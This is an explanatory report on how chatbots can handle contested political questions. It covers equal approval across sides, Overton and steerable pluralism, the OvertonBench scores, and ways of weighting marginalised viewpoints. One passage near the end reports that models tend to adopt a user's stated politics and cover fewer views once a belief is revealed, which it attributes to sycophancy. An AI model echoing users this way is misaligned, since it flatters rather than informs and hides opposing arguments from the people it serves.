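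Another objection, which Stray and colleagues take from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. They answer that their standard already helps small groups, since a side with 10% of the population counts as much as a side with 90%. They add that openly favouring the weaker side would drive its opponents to other sources, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. But the standard helps a small group only if that group forms its own side. Migrant kitchen workers who want a higher minimum wage, for example, are a small part of the side that wants one, so their approval barely affects that side's average. PARETO also did not test whether favouring the weaker side would drive its opponents away. Stray and colleagues leave open the possibility that one side's approval should sometimes count for more.

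They also concede that some issues have more than two sides and that people may dispute who should be included. For such cases they suggest grouping people by opinion, so that with k sides, any like-minded group of at least 1/k of the population (a quarter, if there are four sides) is guaranteed representation. The rule doesn't take the quality of arguments into account, so a good argument that only 5% of people accept isn't guaranteed a place.

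Approval also does not establish that an answer is true. Stray and colleagues expect readers to object to misleading claims, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they call this a question for future research. Hall, whose measure also relies on perception, told Harrison that some matters of fact or principle may have to take priority over users' perceptions of slant. He advises companies to decide which values they will not be neutral about. Companies cannot base that decision on approval scores, because they have to make it before anyone chooses which questions to put to the two sides.

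## The case for presenting the range of views

Maximum equal approval is easiest to apply when a dispute has two sides, but many have more. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found six distinct views among Americans asked about gun control. A chatbot that presents the range of views would set out all six and let the user choose among them.

### Why show people the disagreement

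Someone deciding what she thinks about gun control needs reasons more than a conclusion, and the reasons most likely to test her opinion come from people who disagree with her. A statement of common ground tends to leave those reasons out. The speed-limit statement, for example, omitted one participant's case for lower limits, which a list of views would have included.

The user also can't weigh an argument she never sees. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that when a question has several reasonable answers, a chatbot that gives only one may have picked it arbitrarily or with a bias. Chatbots often give such advice confidently, and it affects people's decisions. Sorensen and colleagues argue that seeing several answers together encourages people to deliberate rather than judge on the spot.

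Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week. If they all read the same opinion on gun control, one company's product stands in for a divided public. A chatbot that sets out the range of views reports that people disagree and why, without having to claim that it knows the right answer or that people agree. Anyone can check that report against surveys.

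Neutrality doesn't guarantee that a model will present the range of views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues observe that one can look neutral by giving a single centrist or generic answer that leaves out minority views.

### One question, three kinds of answer

Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism. One is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In their version, the window for a question contains every reasonable answer. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its reply includes every answer in the window and no others.

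Steerable pluralism adds a second input, *a*, for a perspective such as a religion, a political school or a particular value. The model is steerable if its answer, M(x, *a*), faithfully reflects that perspective. Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as the people in a reference population, G, would.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In their imaginary city, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access. Users there might read the following:

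| Kind of pluralism | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overton | "Some residents want many more car-free streets, for cleaner air and safer walking. Others would add them only with exemptions, for example for deliveries. Others want to keep access as it is, because their work depends on driving." |
| Steerable, when the user asks for an answer that puts people with limited mobility first | "The city should close a street only if people who can't walk far can still reach every door on it. That means drop-off points and parking for disabled drivers before any closure." |
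| Distributional | Of ten users, five read "Yes, expand them widely", three read "Yes, with exemptions" and two read "No, keep access as it is." |

Distributional pluralism is a poor way to answer a person who wants advice, because each user reads one opinion, chosen at random, with no sign that others exist. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for other work, such as testing a survey or simulating a population. They also warn that the model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and that nobody knows which population a general chatbot like ChatGPT should match.

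Ordinary fine-tuning moves models away from distributional pluralism, as the 60 to 40 arithmetic predicts. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that this loss is less serious than it looks, at least for open-ended questions. The paper found that tuned models drop irrelevant and unhelpful material and write longer answers, which combine what an untuned model would have spread over several attempts. On this account, fine-tuning already pushes models some way towards Overton pluralism. It can't do so when answers have to be short, because a model can't fit several views into a multiple-choice reply and would struggle to fit them into the Washington Post's 30 words.

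### How much of the range do chatbots cover?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a test called OvertonBench from 60 questions. Fifteen were political questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and 45 came from PRISM, a collection of questions that people around the world had put to chatbots about work, religion, family and other matters of value. The 1,208 participants matched the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and party.

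For each of three questions, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, then read answers from eight models and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer represented their perspective. They also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

A clustering algorithm grouped people by their votes, putting together those who had agreed and disagreed with the same statements. It chose the number of groups for each question according to how cleanly the votes divided. Poole-Dayan and colleagues preferred this to having a language model sort the statements, because the model's biases might have affected the sorting.

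An answer covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". Coverage is the share of groups that an answer covers, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all n questions:

OvertonScore = (coverage₁ + coverage₂ + … + coverageₙ) / n

If an answer about gun control included only the view that laws should be stricter (held by 61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%), it would cover two of the six views, for a coverage score of 0.33. A weighted version counts each view by the share of participants who hold it, so the same answer would score 0.66. Very rare views therefore matter much less in the weighted score.

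The table gives the scores after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
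| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

A typical answer covered fewer than four groups in ten. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score rises to 0.69, so the models missed different views but together still missed nearly a third. The differences between the models, all since replaced by newer ones, are small, and on the unweighted score only Gemma's differed reliably from the average. A single ranking means little because DeepSeek V3 did worst on the political questions and best on the others.

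These scores probably understate how many views the answers mentioned. Someone whose view gets one sentence out of six might reasonably say that the answer represents it only partly, and a group whose average rating is 3 counts as not covered. Large groups were also hard to satisfy. Seven of the eight models scored below 0.52, the weighted score a model would get by covering only the largest group on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of a large group often disagree about whether an answer speaks for them.

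The models that covered more views also tended to be those that readers had earlier rated as more politically slanted, with a correlation of 0.41. If this pattern held up, developers would have to trade off covering more views against appearing less slanted. But with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

To avoid a new survey for every model, Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the participants' ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven, which makes close agreement likely. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores alone moves Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first and lowers the correlation with the human ranking to about 0.26.

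### Coverage and validity

A model can raise its coverage by listing everything that anyone might conceivably think. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity. Let H be the set of views that people actually support or consider defensible, and M the set of views in the model's answer:

Coverage = number of views in both H and M / number of views in H

Validity = number of views in both H and M / number of views in M

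Suppose people hold six views on gun control and two chatbots answer the question.

| Answer | Views listed | Views that match | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 4 | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Second chatbot | 10 | 5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/10 = 0.50 |

The second chatbot scores higher on coverage, but half of its answer consists of positions that nobody in the reference group supports, which would give users a false picture of the debate. Evaluators must also count paraphrases as a single view, or a chatbot could get credit for three views by stating one popular view in three ways.

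OvertonScore does not measure validity, so an invented view can lower the score only if it takes the place of a real one. Validity depends on who supplied the reference views, so a good argument that no participant thought of would count as invalid.

### Matching a population, or a perspective

Distributional pluralism is the easiest kind to score, provided that a survey has asked people the same question. One common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the model's share and the public's share for each answer:

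TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

A distance of zero means a perfect match, but Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can have a low distance and still fail seriously. If people divide 70, 20 and 10% between three answers and the model gives them 70, 30 and 0% of the time, the distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model can even match the public perfectly overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. If 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group support a proposal, a model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% right.

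For steerable pluralism, a developer might just check that the answer changes when the user asks for a different perspective. Wu and Bodhwani argue that this is not enough, because the model may be moving towards a stereotype. They measure whether steering brings the model closer to real members of the group:

Δ = D(P₀, H) − D(Pₛ, H)

H is now the distribution of answers that members of the group gave, P₀ and Pₛ are the distributions of the model's answers before and after steering, and D is a distance such as total variation. Suppose 70% of farmers oppose a fuel tax, and a model's answers oppose it 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when a user asks for a farmer's view. Steering moves the answers in the right direction but too far, so Δ is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the steered model represents farmers slightly worse than the unsteered one. Wu and Bodhwani would also test models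 on questions where groups hardly differ, since a faithful model should barely change its answers to them.

Overton pluralism has received the least attention. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 works by kind of pluralism and by whose opinions they used. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none examined a particular country or subgroup.

### Training a model to set out many views

The simplest way to get a range of views is to ask for one. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, wanted small models to do it unasked. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with several perspectives on each. They removed near-duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. The training then had three parts:

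1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 16,000 examples taught the model to list its perspectives one by one and then summarise them for the user.
2. Fu and colleagues trained a separate model to judge whether two sentences express the same perspective. Each listed perspective could match only one perspective in the reference data, and a pair counted only if each was the other's closest match.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

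The reward had three components:

R = a·(coverage) + b·(distinctness) + format

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches. Distinctness is the share of the listed perspectives that remain after merging near-duplicates. Suppose there are five reference perspectives and the answer lists six. If it matches four of the five, and two of its six are near-duplicates, coverage is 4/5 and distinctness is 5/6. An answer could receive at most 1.5 points for coverage, 0.3 for distinctness and 0.2 for correct formatting.

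Distinctness was necessary despite its small weight. It stabilized the length of the answers, which otherwise kept growing during training while coverage on the test stayed about the same. But when Fu and colleagues gave it the same weight as coverage, the coverage score on questions with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

They tested the models on held-out ValuePrism situations, using a language model to score how strongly each answer implied the reference perspectives. They also tested the models on an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

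| Model | ValuePrism test (out of 100) | Adapted OvertonBench (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give many perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, without that instruction | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give many perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The small trained model easily beat the far larger GPT-5.4 on the first test but had no lead on the second, so part of its first lead probably came from familiarity with ValuePrism's style. It did better than the same small model without training on both tests, which is better evidence that the method works.

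The data are a weakness because a GPT model wrote ValuePrism's perspectives and people only reviewed them afterwards. Training therefore rewards a model for reproducing another model's predictions of what people think. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the collection may favour majority values. The reward also has no term for validity, so a model isn't penalised for adding a perspective that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others.

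### Training a model to argue either side

In 2024 many openly available chatbots were bad at steerable pluralism. *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asked Vicuna, a small chatbot, for a statement against compulsory organ donation and mentioned religious concerns. Vicuna instead gave the user arguments in favour of organ donation.

Li and colleagues used debates between chatbots to produce better training data. They collected 710 controversial topics, kept 80 for testing, and had GPT-3.5 write short arguments for and against each proposal. Two copies of a ChatGPT model then debated each argument. One copy looked for flaws and raised questions, and the other defended the argument by answering them and improving its case. After two rounds, the defender wrote a final statement that drew on the whole debate. They then fine-tuned a small Llama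 model on these statements, with equal numbers for each side of every topic.

GPT-4 estimated how much of each new statement supported the proposal, without being told which side the model had been assigned. A statement passed if it kept to the assigned side. The trained model passed 97% of the time, compared with 85% for Vicuna and 31% for Llama 2 Chat, which tended to refuse or take a middle position. A model trained on the same topics without debates passed 88% of the time, and a single round of debate raised that to 95%.

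Those models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a developer can train a chatbot to argue either side by giving it equally strong examples of both. It doesn't show that the chatbot can speak for diverse people, because ChatGPT supplied both sides of every debate and nobody who held the views checked whether the statements expressed them well. By Wu and Bodhwani's standard, Li and colleagues measured whether the chatbot argued the side it was told to, not whether it represented that side faithfully.

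### What a wider range costs

As Stray and colleagues object, OvertonScore ignores the added length and the loss of other groups' approval that can come with including more views. Length is a difficulty for political questions, on which OvertonBench found an average of 9.6 groups. A 250-word answer could give each group about 26 words. Developers can reduce these problems by rewarding distinct views, as Fu and colleagues did, or by using the weighted score, which falls only slightly when an answer omits a very rare view. A chatbot could also name each view in a sentence and expand on whichever the user asks about.

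Presenting the range of views is partly meant for readers who will dislike it, since those who most dislike seeing the other side's argument may be the ones who have thought about it least. But if they switch to a chatbot that agrees with them, they won't see the argument at all. In PARETO, including a second view usually lowered approval only slightly, but nobody has run the same test with six or nine views.

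Someone must decide which views are reasonable, which is a harder problem. Sorensen and colleagues' definition admits a view to the window if it has either evidence or popularity behind it, so a belief with little evidence qualifies if enough people hold it. They recognise that a badly drawn window would produce false balance, and suggest that the chatbot state how much support or certainty each view has. They also allow developers to exclude views for reasons such as safety. Even "significant swaths" needs a numerical threshold, and one of 10% would exclude the mixed position on gun control that 5% of participants held.

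Defenders can reply that every goal requires someone to choose which views or people to include. Someone chose the two sides in PARETO and the members of each group that used the Habermas Machine. With a list of views, users can at least see which positions the chatbot included and complain about those it left out. This is a fair reply, although users are least likely to notice that a view is missing if they have never encountered it.

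Steerable pluralism has a different risk, that the model will just repeat its user's views. Ziems and colleagues count personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism, so a chatbot that adopted its user's politics, as in reflective neutrality, would qualify as pluralistic even if the user never read an opposing argument. Models already tend to do this. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split people's written replies to questions into separate claims and measured how many of them a model's answer covered. Coverage fell once the user had revealed a belief, which the paper attributes to sycophancy.

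The best reply to the concern that a chatbot will echo its users' views is to have it argue for one perspective only when asked. A user who asks for the conservative case on taxation knows that she is reading one side, but mentioning that she votes conservative is not a request for that case. A developer could train a model to set out the range of views unless a user asks for a particular one, then compare its answers to the same questions with and without a stated belief. This would protect users from having their views echoed when they hadn't asked for that, but it wouldn't help a user who asks for her own side every time.

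### Several voices instead of one

Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the chat interface. They argue that when a chatbot gives what looks like a finished answer in a single authoritative voice, people think less for themselves, come to share the chatbot's political leanings, and see fewer of the world's values and traditions. Even a model trained for pluralism could lose its variety if the interface merged the different views into one voice.

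One proposal is to show several personas at once. In a mock-up, a Sceptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer the same question side by side, and the user decides which line of thought to follow. The user can also change how many personas appear and how much they differ. The same model would normally write all the replies.

The idea comes partly from multiplayer games, in which players with different roles each see part of the situation and must share what they know. Role-playing games in which one player controls a party usually have three to five active characters, which suggests how many voices a person can follow. Personas that differ only in tone would reinforce what the user already thinks, while personas with nothing in common would be hard to compare. Ghosh and colleagues admit an important difference from games, which is that players put the picture together as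 a team while the chatbot's user has to do it alone.

Most of the evidence is indirect. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment with 94 university students. Those who used a chatbot that asked probing questions scored higher on their research projects and on reflective thinking than those who used an ordinary one, but the questioning chatbot still had only one voice. In another experiment they cite, several AI agents shifted people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did, and younger and less educated people changed their views most. Ghosh and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging but warn that an unbalanced panel could increase the pressure to conform. If three of four personas agreed, a user might find them harder to resist than one chatbot.

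The four personas in the mock-up also represent temperaments and jobs rather than positions on the issue. A Sceptic and an Optimist could both favour a higher minimum wage and differ only about how soon it would help. Because one model writes for all of them, they may share its leanings. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that personas begin to drift from their instructions within about eight turns of conversation. A developer could instead give each persona a view that real people hold, using groups like those in OvertonBench. But the panel, like a written answer, would have room for only about five of nearly ten groups. Somebody would have to decide whether to include only the largest or to reserve some places for people whom selection by size would leave out, such as migrant kitchen workers.

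## The case for giving marginalised viewpoints deliberate weight

Developers pursuing any of the other three goals can easily overlook a group as small as migrant kitchen workers. Advocates of the fourth goal want developers to compensate by deliberately giving marginalised viewpoints more weight in training, or more room in answers, than they would get based on numbers alone.

Supporters of giving marginalised viewpoints deliberate weight make two arguments, one about fairness and one about knowledge. These often appear together, but they justify different kinds of weight.

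### Fairness and knowledge

The argument from fairness is MacKinnon's point that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. Anyone may speak at a town hall. But in *Position*, a paper on AI and democratic debate, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out that such meetings favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and so exclude working parents, shift workers and non-native speakers. Giving every speaker three minutes would treat them equally but wouldn't help someone who is at work that evening. A chatbot learns from text that people had the time and education to write, so its training starts with a similar imbalance. Enríquez and colleagues argue that AI systems used to support public debate should amplify marginalised voices.

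This argument is that everyone should have a say, so it applies whether or not the marginalised view is correct, and it covers anyone excluded from public debate, including people whose opinions the argument's advocates dislike.

The argument from knowledge is that some people's position lets them notice what others miss. A kitchen worker may know that her employer pays her for 30 hours and makes her work 45. An economist relying on payroll records would miss this because the records look lawful. A chatbot that left out this kind of underpayment would give everyone a worse answer about the minimum wage, including users who oppose a rise. People could accept this argument even if they cared nothing for fairness between groups, but it applies only where a group knows something that others have missed.

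### How development loses disagreement

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) treat the knowledge argument carefully in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*. They describe a problem they call perspectival homogenisation, in which some step in building an AI system shuts out or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. It can happen when developers choose raters, combine the raters' judgements or publish the results.

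One of the main examples is the labelling of hate speech. Suppose a post contains a coded insult that only 10% of the available raters would recognise, mostly people it has been used against. If five randomly chosen raters label the post and the majority decides, the post gets the right label less than 1% of the time, because at least three of the five would have to recognise the insult. Recruiting more raters who would recognise it, until they make up 30% of the pool, raises the figure only to 16%.

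Averaging preserves their judgement but weakens it. If the developer records the share of raters who flagged the post, it will typically score 0.1 instead of 0, but a filter that removes posts scoring above 0.5 will still let it through. If the developer publishes only the final verdicts, later users of the data can't tell a harmless post from one that a well-informed minority found vile. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite models that too often label posts in African American English as toxic, and others that fail to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech.

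The example is an exception to the rule of thumb that fine-tuning can safely exaggerate the majority view on questions of fact. Whether a phrase is a known insult is largely a factual question, yet 90% of the raters make the same mistake about it. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore reject the common assumption that disagreement matters only in subjective tasks. Disagreement among medical experts labelling clinical data, for instance, can be informative.

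Diversity helps most when a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on local knowledge, and adds little to routine work. People with different backgrounds bring different facts and methods, so their errors overlap less. Members of a socially mixed group also expect to differ, so they explain themselves more fully, whereas members of a uniform group tend to assume that the others share their knowledge. When people argue, each side has to find evidence for its position, and groups that disagree do better on some logical puzzles. Disagreement among informed people is also a reason to be less confident in the answer. Supporters of giving marginalised viewpoints deliberate weight don't claim that all disagreement is useful or that every minority position deserves to survive.

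Several of these benefits depend on people talking to each other, but raters usually work alone. Fazelpour and Fleisher imagine an evaluator who notices that someone could combine an AI system's output with other datasets to expose private information. If nobody else notices, her verdict looks like an outlier. If she also had to give her reason, the developer could check it. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore propose collecting justifications along with verdicts. They also criticise methods that protect minorities by searching for statements several groups endorse, because these methods can settle a dispute without letting the sides discuss it. This criticism applies to the Habermas Machine, though its critique round partly addresses the problem.

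### Standpoints and group membership

Fazelpour and Fleisher turn to standpoint theory to address which minority of raters a developer should listen to. This body of work by feminist philosophers makes three main claims. First, what people can know depends partly on their social situation, which shapes their experiences and the concepts they have for interpreting them. Second, a standpoint is a set of concepts and skills that people achieve together by reflecting on and resisting the oppression a group faces. Third, people who have achieved a standpoint often know more than others about the matters it concerns. In one of the paper's examples, a Black woman in the United States with the relevant standpoint recognises that the admiring label "Strong Black Woman" can be a harmful stereotype.

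People have to achieve a standpoint, so nobody has one just by belonging to a group. A Black woman who has never had reason to think about such labels may see nothing wrong with this one. An outsider can acquire the standpoint, but only by taking part in the group's reflection and resistance.

A developer who recruits more raters from a demographic group may therefore still not get the knowledge they were meant to supply, and may become falsely confident that everyone relevant has had a say. Recruiting this way also treats each member as an expert on every form of oppression the group faces, which Fazelpour and Fleisher consider a mistake in itself.

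### What machine summaries leave out

In the consensus experiments, people whose opinions the model never received agreed less with its statement. Minority views can get lost even when the model receives them. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping and tariffs. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated, from 1 to 5, how well a machine summary represented it. The researchers used these and other ratings to train a small judge model, which then scored summaries by 18 language models against the individual opinions.

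Researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI will change people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well than the other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI.

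These gaps look tiny partly because of the scale. The judge's range from 0 to 1 corresponds to eight points of raw score, and the five-point rating that people gave covers only the middle half of that range. A gap of 0.08 therefore equals about 0.6 of a point on the five-point rating, which a participant might well notice.

Zhu and colleagues also used software to pick out unusual opinions on all ten questions. The average gap was 0.036, or 0.3 of a rating point, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random. Every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040, so choosing a different model would not have helped much.

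Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a short summary will resemble a common opinion more than a rare one. The software makes that more likely by selecting the opinions whose text is least like the rest. The judge is also imperfect. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with only about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. The minority in this study consists of people with rare opinions, who may be rich and well connected. The results show that summaries tend to lose rare views, whoever holds them, so a marginalised viewpoint is at risk if few participants express it.

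When two models summarised lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions, an opinion's representation neither rose nor fell consistently with its place in the list. This conflicts with the paper's introduction, which lists a bias towards earlier opinions among its findings. The summaries improved as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, but longer lists brought no further improvement.

### When a model speaks for a group

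A developer who cannot recruit many kitchen workers could have a model write what they would say. *The Empty Chair* (2025) investigates a similar tool for policy discussions, which generates personas to raise perspectives that nobody in the room has mentioned. Whether this helps depends on how accurately a model can represent the views of people who are absent.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared answers from four 2023 models with those of 3,200 participants in studies covering 16 American identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of a different group would. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired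 vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people, but also in 23 of 24 for White people, so the problem was not limited to marginalised groups. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is that outsiders write much of the text that names these groups. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

The effect did not appear when the task was to label toxic posts. But on all the questions, the models' answers varied less than real people's. Giving a persona a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of calling him a Black man, often brought the answers closer to those of Black men, but did not close the gap. When the randomness of GPT-4's output was increased, the text became gibberish before the answers became as varied as people's.

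Those models are long out of date, but much newer ones have a related problem. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, against American surveys from 2017 to 2021. In the surveys, the opinions of people who shared two identities differed from the average by roughly the sum of the differences for each identity. The difference for Black Republicans, for example, would be about the difference for Black people plus the difference for Republicans.

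The models mostly kept one identity and ignored the other. Each model makes different errors when it plays a Black person than when it plays a Republican, so its errors when it plays a Black Republican show which identity it is using. In 75 to 82% of cases, one identity explained those errors better than both combined. Because of random noise, that figure would be about 40% for a model that combined the two perfectly and about 84% for one that always dropped an identity. The models most reliably dropped race and religion, which had the strongest influence on real people's answers. The researchers told two models to consider both identities, but this did not fix the errors in either. Dropping an identity is a problem for the fourth goal, since someone can be marginalised specifically for a combination of identities, such as being both a migrant and a woman.

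Other tests give mixed results on whether models make too much of identity or too little. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that four models greatly overestimated how well demographic identity predicts attitudes. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied a small, older model and found that replacing a persona's entire identity changed the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. A developer could therefore get a caricature of a group from one model and the views of a generic American from another.

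The distortion varies by group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that when models played Hispanic or Middle Eastern people, their answers were less varied and used more words that marked the group out. *Unequal Voices* (2025) explains why this can do harm even when each answer is plausible. A queer persona asked about problems at work should mostly talk about the same things as anyone else, because a model that always brings up being queer reduces people to one part of their lives.

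Human outsiders also make mistakes. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), people predicted the judgements of the other gender less accurately than those of their own, especially when women predicted men's. A model's accuracy varied little between the two. A model may be better than a committee at guessing what absent people think, but that isn't a reason to prefer it to asking them.

### How developers can add weight

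The simplest method is to oversample, which means recruiting a larger share of raters from a group than its share of the population. A developer can also count each of the group's ratings more than once. In the invented example below, 10% of the raters are migrant workers, and there are two answers about the minimum wage. One covers only jobs and prices. The other adds a paragraph on employers who ignore the legal rate, which makes it a little too long for most of the other raters.

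| Answer | Other raters | Migrant workers | Average by numbers | Groups weighted equally | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and prices only | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Adds unlawful pay | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first answer wins if every rating counts equally, but the second wins if the workers' share of the total weight exceeds 20%. The developer could achieve this by giving each worker's rating more than 2.25 times the weight of anyone else's. Recruiting more workers is better than giving extra weight to a few, because the extra weight also magnifies the quirks of those few.

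Another method is to optimise for the worst-served group, which extends the idea of rewarding a chatbot for the lower of two sides' scores to any number of groups. With a reward model r for each group g, training maximises

min over g of E[r_g(x, y)]

where E is the average over prompts x and the chatbot's answers y. The developer no longer has to choose a weight but still has to list the groups, and a group that dislikes every answer can dominate the training. The rule would cut everyone else's approval from 0.70 to 0.45 in order to raise that group's from 0.40 to 0.41.

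A fixed weight also fails to adjust to the topic, because the people who know most about hate speech may know nothing special about taxes. Jury learning, a technique from 2022, lets developers choose whose judgements count for each question. A model learns to predict how each rater would label an item. The developer then describes a jury, for example twelve people of whom six belong to the group that a post is about. The system selects raters who fit the description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict. Disagreement stays in the data until someone needs a decision, and anyone who knows the make-up of the jury can object to it. But the developer usually picks jurors by group membership, which does not guarantee a standpoint, and the jurors' votes are a model's predictions.

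Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnerships with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups, whose members are more likely to have achieved the relevant standpoint. For questions about the minimum wage, a developer might pay an organisation of kitchen workers to write sample answers and explain what is wrong with existing ones.

Partnership has an advantage over oversampling that is specific to chatbots. Raters can only choose between the answers they are shown, so if neither mentions unlawful pay, even a pool of only kitchen workers can't reward an answer that does. If sample answers shape a model's stances more than ratings do, as in the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, marginalised people will also have more influence by helping to write sample answers than by rating finished ones. Fazelpour and Fleisher report that approaches which preserve disagreement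 have already produced better systems, but the cases they work through concern labelling and evaluation, so it remains to be shown that the same methods improve a chatbot's political answers.

### Objections and replies

In the table, users see a different answer depending on whether the developer sets the workers' weight above or below 20%, and the ratings don't show which weight is right. Choosing the weight is itself a political decision. A conservative could reasonably suspect that an AI company will pick the groups whose opinions it already shares and call the result a correction.

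Advocates usually reply that equal weighting is a political choice too, since it accepts any imbalance already in the rater pool. This is true, but equal weighting is easier to defend. People who disagree about the minimum wage can agree in advance to count each rater once, but probably not to count some 2.25 times.

It is better to limit the extra weight to what the argument from knowledge supports. The kitchen worker knows what her employer does, and other people can check it, but that doesn't make her an authority on how many lost jobs a higher wage is worth. A developer could therefore make sure answers include her evidence but give her preferred minimum wage no more weight than anyone else's. This fits standpoint theory as Fazelpour and Fleisher present it, because the advantage they claim for marginalised people mainly concerns their own social circumstances. Supporters of the fairness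 argument want more than this, which they have to justify by defending the political choice openly.

People also dispute who is marginalised. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) summarises research in which climate change deniers and the alt-right, described as opinion minorities, tended to have poor experiences with language models. Holding an unpopular opinion is different from having little say because of one's social position, so a wealthy climate change denier doesn't qualify. Evangelical Christians are a harder case, because they may dominate a state's legislature but be scarce among the people who build chatbots. Who is marginalised also depends on the country. Hindus are a large majority in India and a small minority in Pakistan, so a chatbot that uses a single list of marginalised groups will be wrong in some places.

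Developers can reply by drawing up a separate list for each question and country, starting with the people who bear the consequences of a policy and are missing from the data. A chatbot with users all over the world would require a great many such judgements, each open to challenge. Some of these people will also be hard to reach. Wang and colleagues note that training data is unlikely to represent people who have never used the internet, or cultures that value oral tradition over writing.

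People within a group also disagree with each other. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that people interpreted open-ended material in highly varied ways, and that their demographics only weakly predicted their interpretations. Kitchen workers, for example, would probably disagree about the minimum wage. Some would welcome a higher one, while others might fear that their employers would push even more work off the books.

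Standpoint theory does not assume that members of a group agree, but if people gain a standpoint by resisting oppression, a developer could dismiss a worker who opposes a higher minimum wage as someone who has not gained one. Partnership with advocacy groups makes this more likely, because advocates have usually settled on a position. Fazelpour and Fleisher say that a weaker theory, on which people in different social positions have different evidence, supports a similar conclusion. This partly solves the problem, because the dissenting worker has evidence too. A developer who accepts the weaker theory should consult organisations that disagree with one another, and also workers who belong to none.

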